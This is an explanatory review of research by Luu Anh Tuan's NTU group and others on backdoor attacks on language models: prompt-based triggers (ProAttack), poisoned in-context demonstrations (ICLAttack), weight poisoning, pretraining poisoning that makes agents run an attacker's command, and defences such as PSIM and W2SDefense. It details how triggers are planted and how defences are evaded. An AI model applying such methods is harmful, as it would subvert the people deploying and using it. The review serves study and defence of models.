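# Luu Anh Tuan's research on backdoors, jailbreaks and the safety of language models

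## Luu Anh Tuan's work and the terms it uses

Luu Anh Tuan, who also publishes as Anh Tuan Luu, is an associate professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Luu works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Since 2023, Luu has co-authored papers on the security of language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Most of these papers concern backdoors, hidden rules that an attacker plants in a model and that have no effect until a particular word or phrasing appears. A smaller number concern jailbreaks, inputs that get a system to produce what its safety measures are meant to block.

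Luu earned a doctorate from NTU in 2017, according to Luu's home page. Luu's older MIT page lists Siu Cheung Hui and See Kiong Ng as the supervisors, and also lists two years as a research scientist at Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research. From 2018 to 2020, Luu was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT under Regina Barzilay and co-wrote a paper there on using deep learning to estimate how lung cancers respond to immunotherapy. NTU gave Luu tenure in September 2025. Luu is also Chief Operating Officer of the Center for AI Research at VinUniversity in Vietnam, according to the university, though Vietnamese news reports give the title as Executive Director.

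Most of the more than 140 peer-reviewed papers that VinUni credits to Luu are on subjects other than safety, including question answering, topic models, graph neural networks and the efficiency of computer code. The largest grant that Luu leads, worth S$3.4 million, funds research on air traffic flow, though Luu is also a co-investigator on a S$12.4 million centre for trustworthy AI at NTU. The backdoor papers grew out of work between 2021 and 2023 on adversarial word changes. In that work, Luu and several co-authors studied how swapped synonyms or a few stray apostrophes and hyphens cause a text classifier to make mistakes, and how to train models to withstand such changes.

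Luu is seldom the first author, who in this field is usually the person who did most of the work. Shuai Zhao, a research fellow in Luu's group, is the first author of most of the backdoor papers, and Shiqian Zhao is the first author of the paper on image generators. Luu is the corresponding author, the person who answers for a paper and has often supervised it, on ICLAttack (which poisons the worked examples in a prompt), the weak-to-strong attack and the defence W2SDefense. Luu is not listed as corresponding author on ProAttack, which uses an ordinary prompt as the trigger, or on the paper that introduced the defence PSIM. "Luu's research" therefore means the work of a group whose membership changes.

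There is little public record of Luu outside the papers. Luu spoke at a seminar on AI ethics and safety in Hanoi on 2 December 2025, which VietnamPlus covered in *Vietnam advances people-centred AI development*. According to Việt Nam News' *International forum discusses AI ethics and safety for humanity*, Luu wanted Vietnam to secure sovereignty over its AI by following an open-source path. Luu also asked for a national ethics framework, detailed guidelines on deploying large language models, and independent agencies to verify and monitor them. The backdoor papers lend some support to the request for independent agencies, because a country that builds on open models downloads parameters that somebody else trained, and those parameters can contain a backdoor.

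### Backdoors, adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Suppose an attacker can tamper with the training data of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserts a meaningless string such as "cf" into some of the reviews and labels those reviews positive. The string is the trigger, and "positive" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears. The model learns to tell praise from complaint using the untouched reviews, but it also learns from the altered ones that "cf" means positive.

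Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write this as a single training problem. The model's parameters θ are chosen to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the training data:

L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x\*; θ), y_b)

Here f is the model, x an ordinary text with its correct label y, x\* a text that contains the trigger, and y_b the target label. The first term trains the model to label ordinary texts correctly, and the second trains it to give the target label when the trigger is present. Because training optimizes both terms together, a successful backdoor leaves few signs in everyday use.

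Anyone who reads the training data may still notice a furious review labeled "positive". A clean-label attack avoids this by inserting the trigger only into reviews that really are positive and leaving every label correct. The model learns to associate the trigger with praise, and if the association is strong enough, it will later classify a hostile review containing the trigger as positive. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method suits tasks with a short list of possible answers. Existing attacks on tasks with free-text output have had to falsify the answers in the training data.

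To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a model that nobody has tampered with and searches for a small change to one input, such as swapping in a synonym, that produces a wrong answer. Each new input usually needs a new search, whereas a backdoor trigger works on almost any input because the model has learned to respond to it. A jailbreak also works on an untampered model, but it aims to get past the model's training to refuse or past a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts or outputs and blocks what it classifies as unsafe.

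The categories sometimes overlap. Cao and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, so the backdoor has the same result as a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues instead trained a model to treat malicious instructions as the trigger and refusal as the planted response. Some attacks called backdoors leave the model's parameters unchanged and put the hidden rule in the prompt, so the attacker must control part of the prompt used for other people's queries.

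### Measuring an attack

All of this work uses two measures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label, counting only inputs whose true label is different.

Suppose a test set holds 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews. An untampered model labels 940 of the 1,000 correctly, with 30 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 94%. A backdoored copy labels 930 correctly, so the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by one point, to 93%. The tester then inserts the trigger into the 500 negative reviews. If the backdoored model labels 480 of them positive, the attack success rate is 96%.

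If the tester had put the trigger into all 1,000 reviews instead of only the negative ones, even the untampered model would have shown an attack success rate of 50%, because it correctly labels 470 positive reviews as positive and mislabels 30 negative ones as positive. With only the 500 negative reviews, those 30 errors still give the untampered model a rate of 6%, and the 96% should be compared with that figure. An attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy, since a model that answers "positive" to everything scores 100%.

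### The usual triggers and defences

The simplest trigger is a rare word. A string like "cf" occurs almost nowhere else, so a model learns it quickly, but a careful reader spots it just as quickly. A fixed sentence, such as a remark about having watched a 3D film, is harder to notice. The least visible of the standard triggers is a sentence structure. The attacker rephrases whole texts to fit one uncommon grammatical pattern, for instance by opening each with a clause that begins with "when". *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a second survey Luu co-wrote, calls words and sentences explicit triggers, and structure or writing style implicit ones. An implicit trigger adds no out-of-place word, but the rephrasing may change the text's meaning.

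Researchers commonly test three defences against these attacks, all of which clean the input before the model reads it. ONION uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a reference language model. It recalculates perplexity with each word removed in turn, and if the text becomes much more probable without a word, ONION treats that word as a likely trigger and deletes it. For example, removing "cf" from "The plot cf drags" makes the text much more probable, while removing "plot" doesn't make it any more probable. According to Zhao and colleagues, ONION works well against rare strings but poorly against whole sentences and grammatical patterns. Every word in a fluent trigger sentence fits its neighbours, so deleting one makes the text less natural.

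Back-translation translates the input into another language and back. This mostly preserves the meaning, but it may drop a stray string or reword a fixed sentence. SCPD, a defence based on paraphrase, rewrites the input into a sentence structure the defender chooses, to target triggers that ONION cannot detect. Both methods alter every input, including harmless ones, and can lower clean accuracy. ONION, back-translation and SCPD all clean the input but leave the backdoor in the model.

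### What the surveys conclude

The survey by Zhao and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 with Luu as corresponding author, sorts attacks by how much training the attacker has to do. It uses this division because, as models grow, full retraining becomes too expensive for most attackers and most ordinary users.

Attacks that use full-parameter fine-tuning, further training that updates all of a model's parameters, are among those that need the most computing resources. ProAttack and BadGPT are two examples. BadGPT poisons the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training on human feedback, so that the language model acquires the backdoor from those scores. Such attacks can succeed and still visibly damage the model. Kandpal and colleagues reached a high attack success rate, but their model became worse at translation.

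Parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates or adds only a small set of parameters. In LoRA, the best-known method, the original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices A and B whose product is added to W, giving W′ = W + AB. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices have a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. People share these add-on modules freely, which gives attackers a way to spread backdoors. Liu and colleagues merged a malicious LoRA module with harmless ones for coding and mathematics, and the result still carried the backdoor. The weak-to-strong attack also involves parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The paper that introduced PSIM addresses a related problem, weight poisoning, in which the attacker plants the backdoor in a pre-trained model that others later download and fine-tune.

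The attacks that need the fewest resources involve no training. Many exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples, or demonstrations, in its prompt. ICLAttack and BadChain both do this. BadChain adds a false step to the reasoning in the demonstrations. In the survey's example, a sum about sweets correctly gives 11, but an extra step then multiplies it by 2.1 and changes the answer to 23.1.

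The survey's categories are useful, but some attacks don't fit the category they are listed under. The survey lists PoisonedRAG under full-parameter fine-tuning, although that attack adds a few false texts to a database the model retrieves from. It also lists BadEdit there, although BadEdit edits only a small number of parameters. Because the heading alone may mislead, a reader who wants to know what access an attacker needs has to check each attack.

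In their survey, Zhao and colleagues divide defences into those that detect poisoned samples, such as ONION, and those that modify the model. Ways of modifying the model include pruning the neurons that poisoned inputs activate, mixing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one, and knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. W2SDefense uses distillation to make a poisoned model unlearn its backdoor. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most defences rely on prior knowledge the defender may not have, that each covers only some triggers, and that many need extra training or a long search.

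A more basic gap, and probably the most serious, is that nobody has an effective and efficient way to tell whether a model contains a backdoor. The survey makes this criticism of the group's own PSIM paper, which assumes that the model is compromised. Treating every model as poisoned wastes computation and can harm clean models.

The other gaps include clean-label attacks on tasks with free-text answers, a better understanding of how backdoors work inside a network, an agreed measure of success for generated text, and a common benchmark with fixed datasets and poisoning rates. Without that benchmark, the survey can describe dozens of methods but cannot rank them. Several items on the survey's list, including more covert triggers and more attacks without fine-tuning, are also plans for stronger attacks. The authors defend publishing them by arguing that users and defenders need the warning,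 which is the usual argument in security research and is more persuasive when a defence against the attacks follows.

Hu and colleagues, with Shuai Zhao as corresponding author, extend this work to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They classify attacks by what happens to those steps. In an associative attack, the trigger makes the model skip its reasoning and give the attacker's output directly. In a passive attack, the model reasons but follows a planted rule. In an active attack, it generalises a faulty pattern from poisoned examples, as in BadChain and ICLAttack.

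They also report that models with stronger reasoning are more prone to absorb malicious logic from examples. The evidence they cite comes largely from BadChain, and they note elsewhere that attacks using a few poisoned examples are less stable than attacks using fine-tuning, so the trend needs wider testing. Their point that standard measures can miss a successful attack is firmer. The BadReasoner attack makes a model produce needlessly long reasoning but still reach the right answer, so clean accuracy stays high and the attack success rate stays near zero even though the attack worked as intended.

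## Backdoors triggered by ordinary prompts and examples

In two papers, Luu's group tried to make backdoors harder to notice and easier to plant. ProAttack, presented in 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, uses no odd words or false labels. ICLAttack, presented at EMNLP a year later, also requires no training. Both attacks work in the papers' main tests, but in several places the tables show less favourable results than the text describes.

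### ProAttack

Developers often wrap a text in a prompt, such as a question about the sentiment of the sentence that follows, and have the model fill in a blank with the answer. Many wordings of the prompt work about equally well, and in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) used one particular wording as the trigger. They wrapped some training texts from a single class, such as positive reviews, in that wording and used a different one for all other texts, including the remaining positive ones. Every label stayed correct. Because the first wording appears only with the answer "positive", the model learns to rely on it. The model then classifies a hostile review as positive when it has that wording, but still classifies the same review as negative when it has the other.

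The main tests used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), OLID (offensive tweets) and AG's News (news articles on four topics). The attack success rate was between 99.03% and 100% on all three, for both the base and large versions of BERT. On SST-2, the poisoned base model had a clean accuracy of 91.68%, compared with 91.61% for an unpoisoned model trained with prompts. The reported average gain across the three datasets was 0.13 points. The paper's appendix has different figures for OLID, which would turn that gain into a small loss, but a routine accuracy check would miss either change.

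However, the attacker needs a lot of control over the data. The authors poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 training reviews in SST-2, about one in seven. They also trained all of the model's parameters, and the attack is weaker when the model is fine-tuned with LoRA instead.

A second set of tests used only 16 training examples per class (24 for OLID). The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. COLA is a test of grammar, MR is another set of film reviews, and TREC is a set of questions to be sorted by type.

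| Dataset | 2 poisoned | 4 poisoned | 6 poisoned | 8 poisoned | 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.19 | 84.53 | 96.16 | 95.94 | 99.89 |
| OLID | 51.88 | 70.71 | 97.49 | 100 | 99.16 |
| COLA | 70.87 | 96.39 | 97.36 | 100 | 94.04 |
| MR | 63.41 | 48.41 | 63.79 | 57.97 | 83.49 |
| TREC | 63.91 | 85.52 | 95.40 | 96.32 | 97.93 |

Zhao and colleagues write that six poisoned samples are enough for an attack success rate above 95% on SST-2, OLID, MR and TREC. On MR, however, the rate is 63.79% with six samples and only 83.49% with ten. The statement would be true of COLA, so they may have written MR by mistake.

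Six samples also make up nearly a fifth of a training set of 32. Some of the poisoned models barely work. XLNet, for example, reached 100% attack success on SST-2 with ten poisoned samples, but its clean accuracy was 53.65%, close to guessing between two classes. A model that nearly always gave the target label would produce the same two numbers, and the authors report no success rate for unpoisoned models for comparison.

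The claim that ProAttack evades defences also needs correcting, because defences can weaken the attack, though with some loss of accuracy. With BERT base, the paraphrasing defence SCPD cut success from 100% to 41.23% on SST-2 and from 99.54% to 38.80% on AG's News, but success on OLID stayed almost unchanged at 98.91%. SCPD also lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by about 16 points, which few operators would accept on every input. ONION, which deletes improbable words, reduced clean accuracy much less but left success at 75% on SST-2 and 97% on the other two datasets.

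### ICLAttack

In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) poisoned the prompt instead of the training data. They poisoned four to six of the around ten or twelve demonstrations in each prompt.

In one version of the attack, they added a fixed remark about having watched a 3D film to several negative demonstrations, without changing their labels. A query that ends with the same remark then tends to get the answer "negative". In the other version, they left the texts unchanged and altered the words that connect a text to its label, again only in some negative demonstrations. They then put the user's query in the altered wording. The user's own text contains no trigger, and every query in that wording is meant to get the target label.

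Zhao and colleagues report an average success rate of 95.0% across the three datasets on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. As a control, they added the film remark to queries but left the demonstrations clean. Three OPT models then gave the target label to between 0.99% and 2.64% of the queries, which shows that the attack depends on the poisoned demonstrations.

Judging by the accuracies listed with it, that control appears to cover only SST-2, but OLID needs one more than SST-2 does. The target label for OLID is "not offensive", and the reported success rates are consistent with a test set of roughly 859 tweets, 239 of them offensive. A model that labeled every tweet "not offensive" would therefore be about 72% accurate, and the unpoisoned OPT-1.3B scored 72.14%. It may have been giving nearly every tweet the target label before the attack, in which case its 100% success rate on OLID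 means little. The other two datasets still average just under 95%, so the headline result does not depend on OLID.

The attack also worked on much larger models, though somewhat less well. On SST-2, Falcon-180B gave the target label in 86.58% of cases with poisoned demonstrations and 80.76% with poisoned wording.

The position of the trigger matters far more than the size of the model. On OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.78% of the time with the trigger at the end of the demonstrations and the query, 36.19% with it at the start, and 19.80% with it at a random position. One explanation is that the model mostly copies a pattern from the words just before the answer. An attacker can easily end a message with the trigger, but a signature or footer added afterwards might spoil the attack.

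The film remark is also out of place in the sample prompt, where it follows a complaint about a dirty hotel. A rare word did worse, with success rates between 23.10% and 85.04% depending on the model, and an unusual sentence structure averaged 71.73%. Only the version with changed wording inserts nothing odd.

Standard defences did little on average. Across five OPT models, ONION lowered the success rate of poisoned demonstrations from 94.25% to 86.97%, and back-translation lowered it to 93.64%. SCPD lowered it to 67.65% but also reduced clean accuracy by 12.59 points.

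The paper also tested the attack on GPT-4, and it succeeded 92.67% of the time when the model summarised short Chinese texts. The authors changed the labels in the demonstrations and added biased instructions, so this experiment shows that GPT-4 could follow a bad prompt but does not test the clean-label claim.

### The dishonest prompt-writer

The main objection to ICLAttack is that anyone who writes a model's prompt can already steer its output. For example, an operator who wants a classifier to let certain messages through can put that rule in the instructions or in the software around the model.

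Zhao and colleagues answer with the example of a spam filter run by a third party. Customers can submit messages but never see the demonstrations, so whoever controls the demonstrations can let through any message that contains the trigger. Customers would therefore be vulnerable to a dishonest provider, but the example does not explain why that provider would use demonstrations, which work most of the time, instead of a line of code, which would always work.

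The attack makes more sense if the prompt-writer and the operator are different people. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) mentions shared prompt templates, which one person writes and others copy. A developer who checks such a template would find every label correct, but might notice that several unrelated reviews end with the same remark about a film.

The version with poisoned wording is less convincing as a realistic threat. To use it selectively, the attacker must choose the wording around each query as it arrives, and someone with that much control could replace the answer instead.

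Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, criticise earlier work for rarely explaining how a trigger gets into a real system. In their scenario, an attacker distributes a model with a concealed system prompt, standing instructions that the company deploying the model cannot see. The attacker later emails the company sentences in a particular style, such as biblical, and the model adds the attacker's link to its summary or reply. The attack reached 90.0% on GPT-4. However, the concealed prompt states the malicious rule outright. This supports the objection to ICLAttack, because an attacker doesn't need innocent-looking demonstrations if nobody can read the prompt.

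A dishonest model supplier faces a harder task than a dishonest prompt-writer, because the supplier does not know what prompts people will use. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the supplier's task in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* and needed fine-tuning to plant the backdoor. Their attack success rates on SST-2 were 48%, 99% and 100% with models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. ICLAttack's poisoned demonstrations reached 96.81%, 97.91% and 98.35% on the same models. The two attacks solve different problems, although Zhao and colleagues present the comparison as a near-tie achieved without training. The backdoor in Kandpal and colleagues' largest model worked more than 90% of the time on each of twelve prompt formats absent from the poisoned training.

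The two attacks also have different remedies. Kandpal and colleagues found that as few as 500 steps of further training on clean text could remove their backdoor. Training on published books cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 6%, but training on Wikipedia articles left it at 37%. ICLAttack doesn't change the model, so the remedy is to replace or dilute the prompt.

### Tests on other and newer models

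Ren and colleagues, who are at NTU and Beihang University but not in Luu's group, ran ICLAttack again. The table compares their success rates for poisoned demonstrations on SST-2, in percent, with those in the original paper.

| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78 | 99.78 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.45 | 99.45 |
| GPT-J-6B | 98.35 | 71.73 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.91 | 33.66 |
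| LLaMA-2-7B | not tested | 93.26 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | not tested | 47.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 6.86 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.16 |

The drop on GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the same dataset, suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on which demonstrations the attacker picks. Zhao and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. The low figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may partly reflect demonstrations that suited other models better. Even so, those figures don't fit well with the phrase "universal vulnerabilities" in the original title.

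To explain the attack, Ren and colleagues assume that a poisoned prompt teaches the model two things at once, the real task and the attacker's rule. Let r be the weight the demonstrations give to the task divided by the weight they give to the rule. Under their assumptions, the probability of a successful attack is at most

1 / (r + 1)

With r = 3, the limit is 25%. Clean demonstrations raise r and poisoned ones lower it, so the defence adds clean ones. Half of the added demonstrations are similar to the suspect prompt, and the other half are examples that the model already answers correctly with high confidence. On OPT-6.7B, this cut attack success from 99.78% to 30.36% and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. On OPT-66B, attack success was still 76.35%, and accuracy fell by 19 points. The defence also needs an honest person with access to the prompt, and there is no such person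 in the spam-filter example.

More recent open models still follow poisoned demonstrations that contain false answers. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) used the BadChain method, which adds a false step to the worked reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B then gave the attacker's answer 80.82% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 83.3% of the time. After Truong and Le trained the models to look for suspicious steps and phrases, both rates fell below 1%. They tested an odd string of symbols and an archaic phrase as triggers, but did not study triggers based on meaning or context. There is therefore much stronger evidence that false demonstrations can mislead current models than that correctly labelled ones can.

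### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

ProAttack kept the size of each small training set fixed, so its results don't show whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned samples or a certain share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's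 success.

Other experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents use tools covertly, 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B produced no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91.43%. The trigger was the length of the input, so it required no unusual words.

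The attacker's goal probably explains some of this spread. Misclassification, the goal of ProAttack and of most of the ICLAttack tests, was the easiest backdoor to plant overall in *ToxScreen* (2026). It worked at or near 100% of the time on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly points out that Souly and colleagues taught models a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a frontier model to steal data.

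Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more complex behaviour. They trained models as agents that run commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command. The poisoned text amounted to about half a million documents, or 0.1% of the initial training data, and all later training was clean. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily turn up in a user's own request.

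In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts ran the command. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the ordinary trigger, a path, was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in extra text attached to an unrelated task. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

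This is the best later support for ProAttack's central idea that ordinary text can be an effective trigger. It provides less evidence about clean labels, because both Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues paired the trigger directly with the behaviour they wanted. A clean-label attacker has to rely on a weaker association and may need many more samples.

### The argument over publishing attacks

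In the ProAttack and ICLAttack papers, Zhao and colleagues concede that attackers could use the methods, but they defend publication as a warning to users, as they do in their survey. Both papers link to public code and leave new defences to future work, so for a time the attacks were publicly available without new defences against them.

Souly and colleagues published their findings but withheld the code and data. They argue that publishing the findings helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. That reasoning fits ProAttack, which leaves poisoned samples in a dataset, but it fits ICLAttack badly because the customers of a dishonest spam-filter provider have nothing to inspect. Hu and colleagues did release their code, even though their backdoor survives later training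 on clean data.

The case for publishing these two papers is stronger than the case against. Anyone who can edit a prompt could carry out ICLAttack by hand, so the code gives attackers little extra help, and Ren and colleagues later used the attack to develop and test a defence. The overstatements are a more serious problem than the disclosure. A defender who trusted the ProAttack paper's text might dismiss SCPD, which cut the attack's success by more than half on two of the three datasets.

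## Backdoors when only a few parameters are fine-tuned

Most people who adapt a large model train only a small add-on, using LoRA or a similar method. Two 2024 papers from Luu's group, both by Zhao, Gan and colleagues, seem to disagree about how this affects backdoors. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* reports that it makes models more vulnerable, while *Breaking PEFT Limitations* reports that it makes backdoors harder to plant.

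Both results follow from how little a small update changes a model. In the paper on vulnerability, a poisoned model keeps its backdoor after a small update on clean data. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, training a clean model on poisoned data this way often fails to create a backdoor.

### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

To test weight poisoning, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors by updating all of a model's parameters on 800 to 1,500 correctly labelled poisoned samples. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a victim would. They assumed the attacker either had the victim's training data or knew only the victim's task and used similar data, such as IMDB film reviews when the victim would use SST-2.

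With LLaMA, a fixed-sentence trigger and similar data, the attack on SST-2 still succeeded 100% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning, but only 14.19% after full fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates on LLaMA, in percent, after clean fine-tuning. CR is a set of customer reviews.

| Dataset and trigger | Similar data: full | Similar data: LoRA | Victim's data: full | Victim's data: LoRA |
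|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 33.66 | 100 | 35.97 | 100 |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 99.67 | 100 |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 47.19 | 70.85 | 92.30 | 98.57 |
| CR, rare word | 99.58 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CR, fixed sentence | 90.23 | 100 | 99.17 | 100 |
| CR, sentence structure | 90.85 | 97.30 | 91.27 | 97.30 |

LoRA is never safer than full fine-tuning here, but full fine-tuning protects much less reliably than the SST-2 example suggests. With the fixed sentence, the gap between the two methods disappears when the attacker has the victim's data, and on CR full fine-tuning barely helps.

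This is probably because clean data does not contain the trigger, so training on it does not directly correct the model's response to the trigger. The backdoor disappears only if other changes to the model happen to disrupt it, and full fine-tuning makes more of those changes.

Results on COLA, the grammar test, are harder to interpret. The target label is 0, which in COLA normally means "ungrammatical", and inserting "mn" into a grammatical sentence makes it ungrammatical. A clean model might therefore also predict 0, and the paper has no success rates for clean models.

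*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) also reports success rates near 100% under LoRA and proposes a regularised version of LoRA that lowers them. Many of its LoRA figures match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, so it is not an independent replication.

### PSIM

The same paper introduced PSIM, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module, which is designed to detect inputs that contain a trigger. The defender makes two models from the suspect one, a working classifier that is fine-tuned as usual and a detector. To make the detector, the defender replaces the labels in the clean training set with random ones and fine-tunes only a few parameters. Because the random labels are unrelated to the content of the reviews, the detector becomes unsure about ordinary reviews. The trigger doesn't appear in the training set, so the detector stays confident about inputs that contain it.

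Suppose the detector gives "The plot drags" a 52% chance of being negative and a 48% chance of being positive. Neither reaches the 70% threshold, so the review goes to the working classifier. If someone adds "mn" and the detector becomes 98% sure of the target label, the system rejects the review. Zhao and colleagues tried thresholds from 60% to 80% and got the best overall result with 70%, though they used 75% for some models.

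On SST-2, PSIM cut the success rate of rare-word attacks on LLaMA to 0% in every setting. Clean accuracy fell from 95.94% to 94.78% under LoRA when the attacker had only similar data. But on CR, 18.50% of rare-word attacks still worked when the attacker had the victim's data.

PSIM did much worse when the trigger was a sentence structure. On SST-2, LLaMA gave the target label in about 44% to 56% of cases in several settings, including 55.34% under LoRA when the attacker had the victim's data. On CR the rate reached about 60%. One possible reason is that some ordinary training sentences have the same structure as the trigger, so the random labels weaken the detector's response to it. An attacker might also train a backdoor so that the model's confidence in the target label is only moderate and stays below the detection threshold, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

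The harm to clean models that the survey warns of was small in the paper's test on an unpoisoned BERT, where clean accuracy fell by 0.14 to 1.08 points. The extra computation is a bigger drawback, since every input has to pass through two models. PSIM also works only for classification, and it leaves the backdoor in the model.

### Backdoors that fail to take hold

In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao and colleagues trained OPT on poisoned SST-2 reviews with correct labels. A rare-word trigger succeeded 99.23% of the time after full fine-tuning but only 15.51% after LoRA, and ProAttack's success rate fell from 99.89% to 37.84%. A model can label a poisoned positive review correctly from its other words, so the trigger helps little in training, and a small update has less capacity to learn the trigger too.

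Their weak-to-strong attack, also called FAKD, gets around this with knowledge distillation. The attacker poisons a small model, which takes little compute to train in full, and uses it as a teacher while training a few parameters of the large model. This restored the attack success rate to nearly 100% in several settings.

The attack works only if the victim lets the attacker run the whole training process. An attacker with that much control could also falsify labels or fine-tune all the parameters, so the method mainly makes an existing attack less visible and lets it run with fewer resources.

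Later results from the same group suggest that LoRA offers little protection even without a poisoned teacher. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the training data and fine-tuned with LoRA. ProAttack succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen-3-8B and 99.89% of the time on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The low rates on OPT may therefore depend on the model or the training settings, so a company shouldn't count on LoRA to keep a backdoor out.

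### W2SDefense

The group then used the same idea for defence. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces W2SDefense, which uses a small, clean teacher and a large, poisoned student. The teacher is usually BERT, with 110 million parameters, and the students are LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The defender first fine-tunes all of the teacher's parameters on clean data for the task. An extra layer converts the teacher's internal features, which are lists of numbers, to the same length as the student's. The defender then trains the student with LoRA to minimise

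L = α·L_CE + β·L_KD + γ·L_FA

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the student gives the correct label a low probability. L_KD, the distillation loss, compares the student's output probabilities P_s with the teacher's, P_t:

L_KD = T² Σ P_t log(P_t / P_s)

The temperature T, set to 2, softens both sets of probabilities. Without this softening, if the teacher gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and the student gives it 60%, the loss is about 0.23. It falls to zero when the two agree. L_FA, the feature-alignment loss, is the mean squared distance between the two models' final internal features. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

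With a rare-word trigger on SST-2, W2SDefense cut the attack success rate on LLaMA3 from 99.78% to 2.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.05% to 95.83%. The table compares attack success rates (%) after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and after W2SDefense.

| Dataset and trigger | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 99.78 → 2.20 | 99.78 → 6.27 | 92.85 → 7.04 |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 99.89 → 9.79 | 90.21 → 10.01 | 83.06 → 10.89 |
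| SST-2, sentence structure | 17.27 → 15.62 | 17.38 → 14.41 | 24.64 → 17.05 |
| AG's News, rare word | 83.60 → 7.07 | 98.00 → 9.33 | 98.53 → 6.80 |
| AG's News, fixed sentence | 90.67 → 8.67 | 91.60 → 32.80 | 99.47 → 8.40 |
| AG's News, sentence structure | 94.80 → 37.60 | 95.20 → 46.80 | 77.60 → 16.40 |

SST-2 is a poor test of W2SDefense against the structural trigger, because the trigger already had little effect after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. On AG's News, where the trigger was still strong after that fine-tuning, it worked more than a third of the time on two of the three models even with W2SDefense.

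W2SDefense also works on tasks with free-text output. In one test, Qwen2.5 summarised radiology reports, and the backdoor made it write that no special concern was needed. The defence cut that attack's success rate from 95.62% to 0.19%. On mathematics problems, where the backdoor made the model answer 0, the rate fell to about 3%. These tests used only rare characters as triggers, which were the easiest kind to remove in the classification tests.

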